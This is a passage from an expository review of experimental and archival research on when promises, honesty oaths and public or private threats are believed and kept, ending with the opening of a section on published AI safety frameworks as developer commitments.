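When the only alternative was a blank sheet, nearly everyone promised, so the promise revealed almost nothing. Schütte and Thoma think many trustees promised because a blank sheet would have looked suspicious. Trustees in their own experiment could send a friendly greeting instead, and most of those who didn't mean to cooperate didn't promise. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers classified messages, since Charness and Dufwenberg's free-message study and Vanberg's both counted statements of intent as promises. Counting such statements as promises in Schütte and Thoma's data lowers their ratio to 2.0.

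### When circumstances can take the blame

In *Promises, image concerns, and excuses*, Grubiak (2025) varied whether someone who broke a promise could blame it on bad luck. The 254 participants were students in Norwich. In the main part of the experiment, each could earn the right to choose between two divisions of money: £10 for themselves and nothing for their partner, or £6 each. To earn it, they had to count the ones in 15 small grids of digits before the computer cut them off. If they were too slow, the computer picked one of the two divisions at random.

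In some sessions, pairs could first exchange promises to do their best to bring about the equal division, and three-quarters of the pairs did. They learned when the cut-off would come only afterwards. In the condition without an excuse, everyone had five minutes, far longer than the slowest person had needed in a trial run. In the other condition, the cut-off could come at any second within that time, so a partner who got nothing couldn't be sure whom to blame.

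| Chose to keep the £10 | No excuse | Excuse available |
|---|---|---|
| After exchanging promises | 24% (8 of 33) | 51% (23 of 45) |
| In sessions without messages | 79% (38 of 48) | 81% (43 of 53) |

The excuse roughly doubled the rate of broken promises (p = 0.020). It made almost no difference when people couldn't make promises, so they seem to have worried more about looking like promise-breakers than about looking selfish. Grubiak suggests that people felt less ashamed of taking the larger sum because they had worked for the right to choose.

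The excuse was also rarely true. Of the 50 people who exchanged promises in this condition, the computer cut off only five, and it would have given about half of those the £10. About nine in ten of the selfish divisions were therefore deliberate. The participants couldn't know this, because Grubiak had not told them that early cut-offs were rare. A firm that can blame a faulty sensor may be similarly protected if its regulator doesn't know how rarely such sensors fail.

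Even with the excuse, 49% of those who had exchanged promises kept them. Grubiak found no sign that people deceived themselves by working slowly in the hope that the computer would make the selfish choice for them. They solved the grids about as fast as a control group whose choices affected nobody else.

Greenberg, Smeets and Zhurakhovska (2015) ran an experiment in which one player sends another a message that may be false, and they disclosed lies afterwards. Disclosure almost doubled the rate of truth-telling, according to Grubiak's 2019 review. Guilt over disappointed expectations can't explain this, but senders may have feared looking selfish as much as looking dishonest. The messages were also claims about facts, so the experiment bears only indirectly on promises about future conduct.

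### Past conduct and present words

In these experiments, the observer was the person who had received the message. In *Whatever you say, your reputation precedes you*, Bracht and Feltovich (2009) let the trustee's next partner see what he had done. A truster could keep 2 points or pass them on. If she passed them on, the trustee could split the proceeds, leaving each player with 4, or keep all 8. After five practice rounds, 240 participants in London and Exeter played ten more under one of four conditions, and the computer gave them a new partner each round.

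| What the truster knew beforehand | Trusters who invested | Trustees who then split | Average return from investing 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 41% | 1.6 |
| The trustee's message | 41% | 40% | 1.6 |
| The trustee's last choice | 63% | 82% | 3.3 |
| Both | 71% | 88% | 3.5 |

Messages had no significant effect, whether or not trusters could see the trustee's last choice. When they could see it, trustees split the money about twice as often, and trusting them became worthwhile. Trusters invested 83% of the time when they saw that the trustee had split the money last time, and 18% when they saw that he had kept everything.

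The improvement disappeared in the final round, when everyone knew that no later partner would see their choices. Trustees then split about as often as in the groups where nobody could see past conduct. Bracht and Feltovich offer two explanations. Trustees may not have thought far enough ahead to see that reputation would be worthless at the end. Or a few may have preferred to split, and the selfish ones imitated them for as long as a good reputation was worth having. The results are consistent with both. Either way, a good record from the earlier rounds was poor evidence of what a trustee would do when no later partner could see it.

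The comparison puts words at a slight disadvantage, because trustees could say only which of the two choices they intended to make, though some could also send nothing. Bracht and Feltovich note that richer communication, especially face to face, often does increase cooperation. Their result shows that a bare announcement adds little to a record of conduct, but it is weaker evidence about promises that people put in their own words.

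### Why the results conflict

The experiments varied different aspects of what makes a promise public, namely whether others could see the promise, see what the promiser did, or trace a broken promise to a decision.

| Study | What became visible | Less visible | More visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ismayilov and Potters | The promise, to the truster | 39% kept it | 59% kept it |
| Schütte and Thoma | The conduct, and so whether chance was to blame | 81% kept it | 85% kept it |
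| Grubiak (2025) | Whether the outcome was a choice | 49% kept it | 76% kept it |
| Greenberg and colleagues | A lie, to the person deceived | | Nearly twice as much truth-telling |
| Bracht and Feltovich, with messages | The conduct, to the next partner | 40% split the money | 88% split the money |

Schütte and Thoma's results and Grubiak's are the hardest to reconcile, because both studies made it harder to pass off a broken promise as bad luck. A ceiling effect may partly explain the difference, since visibility can add at most 19 points when 81% of people keep a promise in the hidden condition. Schütte and Thoma saw this problem and removed "I will" from the menu in their second version, hoping more people would then make promises they didn't intend to keep. Instead, the share of kept promises rose from 77% to 88%.

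Grubiak's participants probably included more people who promised reluctantly, because their only alternative was to say that they didn't want to commit themselves to anything, which sounds much less friendly than "Hello!". They had also promised only to do their best, which makes a broken promise easier to excuse.

The two results may not conflict. With so few promisers, a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of visibility runs from −12 to +20 points in Schütte and Thoma's data and from +6 to +48 in Grubiak's. A true effect of 10 or 15 points would fit both. Grubiak mentions mixed results from Cadsby and colleagues, while more recent studies of campaign promises and honesty oaths found that observability mattered. Visibility probably helps people keep promises, but the size of the effect is uncertain and seems to depend on how many promisers are reluctant.

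The private conditions were also not completely private, as Schütte and Thoma acknowledge, because the experimenter could always see whether a trustee had kept his promise. Some trustees may have behaved well for that reason. Deck, Servátka and Tucker (2013) ran a version in which the experimenter couldn't link choices to people. But Grubiak reports that promises had no effect in their ordinary version either, so the comparison couldn't show whether promises work because the experimenter is watching.

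### Small stakes and anonymous strangers

A participant who broke a promise gained €2.50 in Munich, €4 in Jena or £4 in Norwich. The only other participant who might find out was usually an anonymous stranger who couldn't punish him. In the breach-cost model, this makes the outside penalty, K, close to zero, so the experiments mostly measured inner costs, such as guilt and embarrassment. They don't show how people behave when they could lose customers or their job by breaking a promise, or when keeping it would cost a firm millions.

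We also learn little from these experiments about who chooses to promise. In both Schütte and Thoma's experiment and Grubiak's, people learned how visible their conduct would be only after they had promised. This isolated the binding effect but removed any selection effect, because nobody could decide against promising for fear of being seen to fail. Lang and Schudy's experiment on campaign promises (2023) is an exception. According to Grubiak's summary, transparency led people to break fewer promises but also to make less generous ones. Being seen by one truster also doesn't increase what a trustee gains from being believed, whereas a press release can increase what a firm gains.

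Another difficulty is that the people who have to keep an organization's promise may not be the ones who made it. In Vanberg's experiment, people tended to honour their own promises but treated recipients no better when someone else had promised them something. Similarly, a chief executive who inherits a safety promise from her predecessor may still care about the firm's reputation, but she has less reason to feel that she gave her word.

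## An experiment with public and private honesty oaths

In most of the trust-game experiments, people chose whether to promise, which makes it hard to separate the effect of promising from differences between people who promise and people who don't. Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2026), in *Promise-Keeping and the Internal Judge*, avoided this problem by making every speaker swear the same oath and varying who knew about it. The speakers gained from being believed whether or not they told the truth, like the firm that wants its regulator's confidence. The study is a working paper from March 2026 and has not yet been peer reviewed.

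### Three cards and two kinds of lie

An adviser sees three cards, each equally likely to show a star or a blank. She can report any number of stars from 0 to 3 to an investor, who can't see the cards. He either keeps his 100 tokens or invests them, and the computer then draws one of the three cards. If he invested, he ends up with 300 tokens for a star and 30 for a blank. The adviser gets 230 tokens if he invests and 30 if he doesn't, whatever the card shows. Since 100 tokens are worth €4, persuading him to invest earns her an extra €8.

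| Stars | Chance of this hand | Investor's average payoff from investing | Investors who invested when a truthful computer gave them the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 30 | 1% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 120 | 18% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 210 | 99% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 300 | 99% |

An adviser with one star or none therefore has a strong reason to claim more. In theory, her announcements are uninformative, and an investor who doesn't mind risk should always invest, because the average hand is worth 165 tokens to him.

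If the adviser claims three stars and the computer draws a blank, the investor knows she lied. Falsely claiming three stars is an exposable lie (Kingsuwankul and colleagues call it "detectable"). The draw exposes it one time in three if she has two stars, and every time if she has none. Claiming two stars when she has one is a deniable lie, because a blank doesn't prove she lied. An honest adviser with two stars would also see a blank a third of the time.

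The 757 participants, mostly students at engineering and business schools in Lyon, took part in one of six treatments.

| Treatment | Participants | Did the advisers swear an oath? | Did the investors know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oath | 152 | No | – |
| Private oath | 146 | Yes | No |
| Anonymous private oath | 150 | Yes | No |
| Public oath | 154 | Yes | Yes |
| Honest advisers, oath concealed | 77, all investors | Yes, in earlier sessions | No |
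| Lying advisers, oath known | 78, all investors | Yes, in earlier sessions | Yes |

In the first four treatments, participants kept the same role for 18 rounds and changed partners at random, so advisers couldn't build a reputation. One round counted for payment. Before the first round, advisers in the oath treatments typed a sentence swearing on their honour to behave honestly and "always tell the truth". In the private treatments, investors typed a neutral sentence about the Nobel Prize in Economics so that they wouldn't wonder what everyone else was typing. Even without an oath, the instructions told advisers to announce the number of stars they had.

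In the anonymous treatment, the experimenter could not judge individual advisers, because nobody could connect an adviser's choices with her name. Someone who knew nothing about the study handed out the payments in envelopes.

### What the oath did to the advisers

| | No oath | Anonymous private oath | Private oath | Public oath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers who always told the truth | 9.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% | 74.0% |
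| Announcements that were false | 52.3% | 29.2% | 27.7% | 10.8% |
| Exposable lies, when possible | 25.2% | 10.4% | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| Deniable lies, when possible | 57.4% | 38.1% | 37.9% | 13.8% |

Advisers who took a private oath were about four times as likely to be consistently honest as those who took none, even though investors did not know about the oath. The result was almost the same when the experimenter could not identify oath-breakers. In the breach-cost model, advisers who swore privately faced no greater outside penalty than those who had sworn nothing, so the oath must have raised m, the inner penalty for lying.

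Telling the investors about the oath raised the share of consistently honest advisers by another 34 percentage points. Fear of exposure can't explain much of this, because lies that advisers could deny became rarer too. Lying had also become more tempting, since investors put their money in after 97.7% of three-star claims when they knew of the oath, compared with 89.5% when they didn't. So an audience can apparently make lying feel worse to the person who took the oath, as well as increase the penalty from others.

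Kingsuwankul and colleagues suggest that an oath feels more solemn when the other person knows about it, so breaking it feels like a betrayal. Guilt about disappointing people could also explain the results. At the end of the sessions, advisers estimated that investors believed 80% of two-star claims under the public oath and 59% under the private one. A liar in the public treatment could therefore expect to disappoint her partner more.

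The two treatments also introduced the oath slightly differently. In the public treatment, it appeared in everyone's printed instructions, while in the private one, advisers first saw it on their screens and learned that the investors didn't know about it. Some advisers may have taken the oath less seriously because the experimenters were hiding it from the investors.

The group without an oath contained more men (66% of advisers, compared with 44% in both the private and public treatments), and men lied more than women. But the effects remained large when the researchers controlled for gender, so this imbalance doesn't explain the results.

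### A two-part cost of lying

To explain both how many advisers lied and which lies they chose, Kingsuwankul and colleagues propose that an oath adds two costs:

cost of a lie = α + β if the lie is exposable

cost of a lie = α if the lie is deniable

An adviser under oath incurs a penalty α for any lie, and α is larger when the oath is public. This penalty determines whether she lies at all. She incurs an extra penalty β only for lies that a blank card could expose, so she favours lies she can deny. The evidence for β comes from advisers who lied at least once.

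| Advisers who lied at least once | No oath | Anonymous private oath | Private oath | Public oath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of advisers | 69 | 46 | 44 | 20 |
| Exposable lies, when possible | 27.8% | 16.9% | 15.9% | 15.0% |
| Deniable lies, when possible | 63.2% | 62.2% | 62.8% | 53.2% |

If breaking an oath felt equally bad whatever the lie, anyone who broke it should have told the most profitable lie, which was to claim three stars. In the private treatment, investors put their money in after 89.5% of three-star claims and 72.6% of two-star claims. Most oath-breakers still claimed two stars, which meant giving up about €1.35 on average if that round counted for payment.

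The oath-breakers don't seem to have weighed the risk of exposure very carefully. Under the private oath, they claimed three stars 15.5% of the time when they had none, 14.5% when they had one and 18.5% when they had two, though the chance of exposure fell from 100% to 67% to 33%. The size of the lie doesn't explain their choices either. Claiming three stars with one and claiming two with none both exaggerate by two stars, but oath-breakers chose the second far more often (53.7% against 14.5%).

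It isn't obvious whom these advisers were hiding from. An investor who caught an adviser lying didn't know that the adviser had also broken an oath, so the oath should not have made getting caught more embarrassing. The experimenter could see every lie, deniable or not. Kingsuwankul and colleagues conclude that the advisers answered to an "internal judge". They knew they had broken their word but avoided creating undeniable proof of it.

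On this account, oath-breakers avoided exposable lies about equally in public and in private because publicity raises α but doesn't change β. The evidence that β doesn't change is much weaker than the evidence for an inner cost. The researchers acknowledge that only 20 advisers broke the public oath. Their regression results imply a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points either way, so a public oath might have nearly eliminated exposable lies among oath-breakers or almost doubled them.

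The 20 people who broke public oaths may also have been bolder liars than the 44 who broke private ones. If publicity made the more cautious liars honest and some of the bolder ones cautious, the average could have stayed the same. Kingsuwankul and colleagues think this unlikely because the two changes would have to offset each other almost exactly, but with so few people, a rough balance would be hard to distinguish from an exact one. In an earlier version of the paper, *Why do oaths work?* (2025), they interpreted the same data differently, giving weight to how advisers looked to other players as well as to themselves.

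### Whether the investors believed them

The first round shows how investors judged the oath before they had any experience of the advisers. The researchers combined the treatments in which investors knew of an oath and compared them with the other treatments.

| Announcement in the first round | Invested, no oath known | Invested, oath known |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 star | 8.0% of 100 investors | 17.5% of 40 |
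| 2 stars | 90.4% of 135 | 88.9% of 72 |
| 3 stars | 78.9% of 66 | 95.3% of 43 |

Without an oath, investors trusted the strongest claim less than the middling one. Knowing about the oath removed that suspicion (p = 0.028) but did not change their trust in two-star claims. Kingsuwankul and colleagues infer that investors expect an oath to bind a speaker only when she cannot be evasive.

That may be right, but the comparison gives it only modest support. About nine in ten investors already accepted two-star claims, so the oath could not have raised that figure much. The result for three-star claims depends on small groups and would not have been significant if two more of the 43 investors had declined.

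The oath made the announcements themselves more informative. If every adviser with three stars said so, the likelihood ratio of a three-star claim is 1 divided by the rate at which other advisers falsely made it. One hand in eight has three stars, so the odds of three stars before the claim are 1 to 7.

| | No oath | Private oath | Public oath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a three-star claim | 4 | 10 | 26 |
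| Chance that the claim is true | 36% | 60% | 79% |
| Investors' average estimate at the end | 44% | 61% | 83% |

By the end, the investors' estimates were close to these figures, even in the private treatment, where they had not been told about an oath. Investors under the public oath invested less often than those without one but earned more (159.9 tokens on average, compared with 149.7), because honest advisers had warned them against investing in the worst hands.

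The last two treatments tested whether investors were responding to the oath or to the advisers' record. Both used announcements from the public-oath sessions and lasted 27 rounds. One group saw the usual, mostly honest announcements but was not told about the oath. The other group knew about the oath, but the researchers had selected advisers who, as a group, lied about as much as people who had taken no oath.

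| Share who invested | After a two-star claim | After a three-star claim |
|---|---|---|
| Honest advisers, oath concealed, rounds 1–18 | 82.2% | 92.1% |
| Honest advisers, oath concealed, rounds 19–27 | 84.7% | 95.2% |
| Lying advisers, oath known, rounds 1–18 | 74.9% | 92.0% |
| Lying advisers, oath known, rounds 19–27 | 64.1% | 80.2% |
| No oath, rounds 1–18 | 70.5% | 77.8% |
| Public oath, rounds 1–18 | 85.8% | 97.7% |

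Investors who did not know about the oath but met honest advisers came to trust them almost as much as those who knew. Where the advisers lied, trust eventually fell to about the level seen without any oath, but over the first 18 rounds, investors who knew of the oath still accepted 92.0% of three-star claims, many of them false. They saw a card after every announcement, whereas a regulator may wait years to see clearly whether even one of a firm's reports was true.

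### An oath that everyone takes

Advisers could leave the experiment if they didn't want to swear, but none did. The oath's likelihood ratio was 1, so the experiment shows a binding effect but can't show a selection effect. Because the oath changed how advisers behaved, an investor could still learn more from what they said afterwards. Similarly, if every firm had to swear to report its safety tests truthfully, the regulator couldn't use the oath to identify the honest firms, but she might learn more from their reports.

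Making an oath voluntary doesn't guarantee that only honest people will take it. *Promise-Keeping and the Internal Judge* notes that few people refuse when experimenters merely offer one. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, offering an oath reduced dishonest messages from 56% to 41% (p = 0.070), but comparing people who got the offer with people who didn't cannot show whether honest people were more likely than liars to sign.

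A much larger study helps put a limit on how informative signing can be. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) tested 21 oaths in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, and their 2024 preprint, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, gives the details. The 21,506 British and American participants earned about 49 pence each by sorting numbers. They then reported their income and paid 35% of the reported amount to the Red Cross as a "tax". Participants could skip the oath, but only 444 of the 20,553 who saw one did. About 5,100 of those 20,553 then under-reported their income. Even if all 444 refusers were among them, 91% of the dishonest participants would still have taken the oath, so the likelihood ratio of oath-taking as evidence of honesty could be no higher than about 1.1.

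### What the oath says

Zickfeld and colleagues found that wording mattered. Compliance in the table is the share of their true income that participants reported.

| Oath | Compliance | Participants who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| Declares that the information will be honest | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| Swears the same "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| Names the income report specifically | 89.7% | 18.5% |
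| Adds that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |

Ten of the 21 oaths did better than no oath after a correction for the number of comparisons. The most effective one named the specific act, and it worked better when people retyped it than when they ticked a box. None of the other 20 clearly beat the plain declaration after the correction, so the ranking is only suggestive. Experts' predictions of which wordings would work best were almost unrelated to the results, which is a reason to test a pledge before requiring it. Still, a promise to report the result of a named test would probably work better than a promise to act responsibly.

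Swearing on one's honour did little in this study, while a similar oath had a large effect in Lyon. Zickfeld and colleagues suggest that appeals to self-image or social image may work better when other people are watching. That could explain why the public oath worked in Lyon, but not why the anonymous one did too. The anonymous oath may have worked partly because there was much more dishonesty to prevent. More than half of the announcements in Lyon were false without an oath, whereas 69% of the tax-game participants without one were already honest. The Lyon advisers also had a partner who could lose money by believing them.

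Other studies give further reason to expect smaller effects than Lyon's. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a series of experiments in which oaths reduced dishonesty by an average of only 0.13 standard deviations, and in one of them the oath increased it. Commitment to another individual had no effect on dishonesty, which is hard to reconcile with the extra honesty that Kingsuwankul and colleagues found when investors knew of the oath. Kingsuwankul and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which cheating in an exam doubled after students had to sign a pledge.

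The stakes in these experiments were low. A successful lie in Lyon was worth €8, and only if the computer picked that round for payment, while participants earned about €20 on average for the whole session. In the Max Planck Society's *Oath against tax evasion*, Isabel Thielmann, one of the researchers on the tax study, says the study's results are difficult to generalize to real tax evasion. It is harder still to draw conclusions about a company whose executives signed an oath years ago from a student who has just typed one out.

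The oath that Dutch law requires bankers to swear is closer to that case. Kingsuwankul and colleagues cite a field study by Weitzel and Kirchler in which reminders of the oath improved real advisers' loan recommendations. But when Kingsuwankul and colleagues surveyed 198 people in the Netherlands, only 53.5% were sure or thought it likely that bankers had to swear an oath. In France, which has no such oath, 28% gave one of those answers. Some of the Dutch respondents were therefore probably guessing, and a banker who breaks this public oath may well have a customer who has never heard of it.

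## Public and private threats in international crises

The stakes in an international crisis are much higher than the €8 an adviser gained by lying successfully in the Lyon experiment. A government that bluffs successfully can gain territory, and one whose bluff fails may have to choose between a humiliating retreat and a war. Both sides gain from exaggerating their willingness to fight, so crises are a hard test of whether anyone should believe them. Crises also leave good records, and once a government declassifies its files, researchers can read what its leaders privately thought of an opponent's threats.

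Audience-cost theory predicts that public threats are more credible than private ones because onlookers penalize leaders who back down. Kurizaki defends secrecy without disputing this, arguing that private threats work because they are easier for the target to give in to. Katagiri and Min (2018) went further in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, arguing that officials learn more from private threats than from public ones.

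### The Berlin Crisis in 18,000 documents

After the Second World War, the United States, Britain and France held West Berlin, which lay more than 100 miles inside East Germany. In November 1958 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly gave them six months to leave, or he would give East Germany control of the access routes, which it might close. He withdrew this ultimatum by May 1959, but issued another in June 1961. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall that August, and in October Soviet and American tanks faced each other 100 yards apart.

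Katagiri and Min gathered evidence on Soviet and East German signals, and on American reactions to them, from 1958 to 1963.

| What they wanted to measure | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile actions | *New York Times* reports | 91 events |
| Private statements | Classified cables to the State Department | 3,977 documents |
| Public statements | Broadcasts and press releases translated by the CIA's Foreign Broadcast Information Service | 10,715 documents |
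| American beliefs about Soviet resolve | White House files on Berlin | 3,726 documents |

To find the actions, the researchers read 1,601 articles containing words such as "seize" and "raid", and kept the events that involved costly military hostility. In 81 of the 91 events, soldiers stopped or detained a military convoy or transport. Seven were nuclear or missile tests, and the other three were a blockade, the shooting down of a plane and the building of the Berlin Wall.

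Katagiri and Min divided the documents into 300-word segments and classified about 1,900 by hand. A Soviet or East German statement counted as showing resolve if it expressed a willingness to use force over Berlin or to close the access routes. A White House segment counted if officials seemed worried about that willingness. They then trained a statistical model to classify the rest based on their wording. In December 1963, for example, the Soviet ambassador complained in confidence that American soldiers had thrown stones and bottles at East German border guards, and warned that such incidents could lead to armed clashes. The model gave this message an 89% probability of showing resolve, compared with 7% for a public notice that a delegation from Guinea had landed in Berlin.

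Finally, they compared the number of threatening statements and hostile actions each week with that week's number of White House documents expressing concern, which averaged about 2.5. The table, drawn from their April 2018 manuscript, shows how much one additional signal eventually changed the number of documents. The estimates control for American elections, other military disputes between the two countries, and Kennedy's presidency.

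| One additional signal | All speakers, no controls | High-ranking speakers only, with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile action | +16.5% | +11.6% |
| Private threat | +2.6% | +5.4% |
| Public threat | −1.1% | +2.8% |

Actions had the largest effect, followed by private statements and then public ones. Katagiri and Min took the standard theory to predict that public statements would have the largest effect, or the same effect as actions, and that private statements would have the smallest. In all four versions of their main model, the effect of private statements was statistically significant and the effect of public statements was not.

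However, this doesn't show that the two effects differ from each other. The effects of private and public statements differ significantly in only one of the four versions, the one with all speakers and no controls, according to a rough calculation from the manuscript's standard errors that treats the estimates as independent. The same is true of actions and private statements. The ranking is therefore less certain than it looks, especially for high-ranking speakers.

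Actions may also have ranked first because they partly carried out the threat. The Soviets threatened to cut off access to Berlin, and soldiers who stopped a convoy were already doing that on a small scale. American officials could take this seriously without thinking of it as a costly signal.

### Are public statements noisier?

Katagiri and Min explain their ranking by noise, meaning false or irrelevant information that makes a signal harder to notice or interpret. The translation service recorded thousands of public statements about Berlin, far more than senior officials could read. The National Security Council explicitly discussed Germany or Berlin in only 13 of 172 meetings between 1958 and Kennedy's death in 1963. Public statements also had to serve several audiences at once. In October 1961, Kennedy told Khrushchev that their private letters could be free of Cold War "polemics" because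 the two men were writing only to each other.

In a summary for the Midwest Political Science Association, Min applies the argument to Donald Trump's hostile tweets about North Korea in 2017 and early 2018. North Korea was also hearing more measured statements from other members of the administration at the time.

Public threats can lose the advantage that audience costs give them if officials often misread public statements. Suppose that governments willing to fight make a public threat 90% of the time and unwilling governments do so 30% of the time, so that a public threat has a likelihood ratio of 3. If overworked officials miss 20% of public threats and mistake ordinary rhetoric for a threat 40% of the time, they will report a threat from 76% of the willing governments (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4) and 52% of the unwilling ones. The ratio falls to about 1.5. The officials would learn more from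 a private threat with a ratio of 2, provided they read it correctly.

The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it in the Berlin documents is weak. Katagiri and Min measured noise as the variance of the model's scores across statements. Among high-ranking speakers, the variance was 0.029 for public statements and 0.019 for private ones, a highly significant difference. But scores can also vary a lot because the statements are informative. If Soviet diplomats had made equally severe threats every week, whatever their government intended, their scores would not have varied, but the threats would have been useless as a warning.

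In the most dangerous months, from June to November 1961, public statements scored 0.37 on average, compared with 0.31 during the rest of the period. Private statements averaged 0.48, compared with 0.46, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Public statements therefore seem to have followed the danger at least as closely as private ones did. Those months contained too few weeks for Katagiri and Min to estimate the effects of the signals separately, so they couldn't test their ranking when a public ultimatum should have mattered most.

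The model was also worst at classifying public statements. In the rarer of its two categories, presumably threats, its labels matched the human coders' for only half of the public segments, compared with 72% of private segments and 81% of White House segments. If the model missed half of the public threats, it probably made them look less influential than they were, even if the White House noticed every one. The measure of American beliefs has problems too. One White House passage that scored 0.94 lists ways the United States itself might use nuclear weapons.

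#### Who chose the private messages

Soviet officials chose what to say in private, and they may have kept private warnings for matters they considered serious. If so, the White House was responding more to the subject of a warning than to the fact that it was private. American diplomats then chose which conversations to report to Washington, while the translation service recorded public statements in bulk. Private statements might have lost some of their advantage if experienced diplomats had also picked out the few public statements that mattered.

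Other events could have prompted both the cables and the White House memoranda. In August 1962, guards at the Berlin Wall shot Peter Fechter, a young East German who was trying to escape. His death caused great anxiety in West Berlin, and the measure of private threats rose sharply. The shooting fits none of the five kinds of action that Katagiri and Min counted, so some of its effect may appear in their model as an effect of the cables. Their results largely held when they used the previous week's signals instead, which makes a common cause less likely but doesn't rule it out.

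The study also covers only one crisis and one government's view of its opponent. By June 1961, American officials had seen Khrushchev abandon a public ultimatum, so they had good reason to discount the next one. They might have reacted differently to a leader who had never backed down.

### How surveys measure audience costs

Archives are less helpful for finding out whether the public would punish a leader who backed down. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for these audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. But leaders who expect to be punished can avoid backing down, so the record may be misleading. Suppose voters would remove 60 of 100 leaders for backing down and forgive the other 40. If the leaders know this, the 60 will either make no threats or carry out the ones they make. Only leaders among the other 40 will back down, so a historian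 would find that voters forgave every leader who did.

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem with experiments inside opinion surveys. Tomz randomly assigned respondents to read about either a leader who makes a threat and backs down or one who stays out of the dispute. The audience cost is the difference in approval between the two. Tomz found audience costs in a wide range of conditions, and they were larger when the leader had escalated further and especially evident among politically active people.

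A leader deciding whether to carry out a threat also has to consider how voters would react to a war. If backing down would lower approval by 10 points and fighting would lower it by 20, concern for approval gives the leader no reason to fight. Trager and Vavreck (2011) point out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz did not compare these two losses of approval. In the breach-cost model, he measured part of k but not c. Trager and Vavreck therefore ran two survey experiments that measured approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war.

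Respondents may also have disapproved of the threat itself. Someone who thinks the leader was reckless to threaten war will rate the leader lower than if the leader had stayed out, but might disapprove even more if the leader went to war. The leader incurs that part of the penalty just by making the threat, so it gives the leader no reason to carry the threat out.

### Does the other side notice?

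Audience costs can make a threat credible only if the opponent knows about them. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) tested this in October 2025 with 1,404 Americans recruited through Prolific, a paid-survey website. The participants read about a dispute in 2035 between the United States and "Country A", which objected to an American base in a neighbouring country. Country A was either a democracy or a dictatorship, and in half of the versions it threatened to remove the base by force.

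Respondents first judged how likely Country A was to attack if the Americans stayed. They then learned that it had not attacked, and said whether they thought Country A's people would approve of their leader.

| Effect of a threat, compared with no threat | Democracy | Dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Share who thought an attack was likely | +21.8 points | +23.7 points |
| Share who thought Country A's people would approve after it backed down | −27.1 points | −30.0 points |

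The respondents expected a leader to lose support after an empty threat, and they expected this equally in democracies and dictatorships. Many scholars have argued that democratic leaders have more to fear because voters can remove them. Takei and colleagues conclude that dictators can also commit themselves to a threat by risking this loss of support.

The experiment had no private threats, so it cannot show that publicity caused the increase of about 22 points. Respondents may have thought that a country that threatens to attack is more likely to do so. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to hold the threat constant and change only who hears it.

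Two conjoint experiments compared public and private threats. In a conjoint experiment, respondents judge cases in which several features vary at random, so researchers can estimate the effect of each feature separately. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2024) used this method with 1,203 Americans. Both kinds of threat made respondents think a country was more likely to stand firm, and public threats had a slightly larger effect. The size of the effect also depended on conditions at home. The study set out to examine conditions such as the public's hawkishness and the leader's unpopularity, and it treats this result as evidence that audience costs were responsible.

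The other experiment, *Threat Construction and Coercive Credibility* (Lupton 2024), found almost no evidence that it mattered whether a threat was public or private. The wording mattered more. Respondents found precise threats more credible than vague ones, which fits the earlier evidence that an oath works better when it names a specific act. They found threats less credible when the leader justified them by appealing to reputation. This fits poorly with audience-cost theory, since a leader who says the country's reputation is at stake should find it harder to back down.

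### Cables and vignettes

The surveys avoid the main weakness of the Berlin study because researchers, not governments, decided which threats were public. But they also remove nearly all of the noise, since respondents read a short description that states plainly whether a country made a threat, whereas an official in 1961 had to find the threat among thousands of speeches and broadcasts. Both sets of results could be right, because a public threat may be slightly more believable to people who notice it but also easier to miss or misread. No study here tested this explanation directly.

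Officials may also think differently from the public. Takei and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that Khrushchev did not take American domestic politics seriously during the Cuban missile crisis, though Kennedy's televised speech is a standard example of how a leader creates audience costs. They also cite an experiment in which members of the Israeli parliament judged resolve much as ordinary Americans did. This gives some support for using ordinary citizens in such studies, but the politicians were also responding to a survey. The experiment doesn't show how they would interpret a cable during a real crisis, when they would know the opposing leader's history and might have to act on their conclusion.

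Both the archives and the surveys show that private threats affect what people believe, even though the theory of cheap talk gives a receiver little reason to take them seriously. Neither source shows that making a threat in public adds much to its credibility. The only evidence that private threats are more influential than public ones comes from Berlin, and the small advantage for public threats appears clearly in only one of the two conjoint experiments. The evidence that actions matter more than either kind of threat comes from the archives, since these surveys did not compare words with actions.

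These studies all measured what receivers believed, not how often the threats were sincere. If American officials paid little attention to Soviet public statements, they may have been overlooking good evidence or sensibly ignoring bluster. To tell which, a researcher would need to estimate the likelihood ratio of a public threat.

A government can also use both channels together. Katagiri and Min suggest that leaders may use private messages to tell an opponent which of their public statements to take seriously. The firm with the safety test could do the same by publishing its promise and sending the exact wording to the official responsible for the case. The regulator would then be less likely to overlook the promise, and customers and investors could still hold the firm to it.

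## Published AI safety frameworks: what they promise, what outsiders can see and what a breach costs

AI developers have made real promises much like the invented firm's promise to delay its launch after a failed test. These promises appear in safety frameworks, documents in which a developer states which risks it will test for and what it will do when its models reach certain thresholds. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most of this work is still voluntary, though a few governments have begun to turn parts of it into law.

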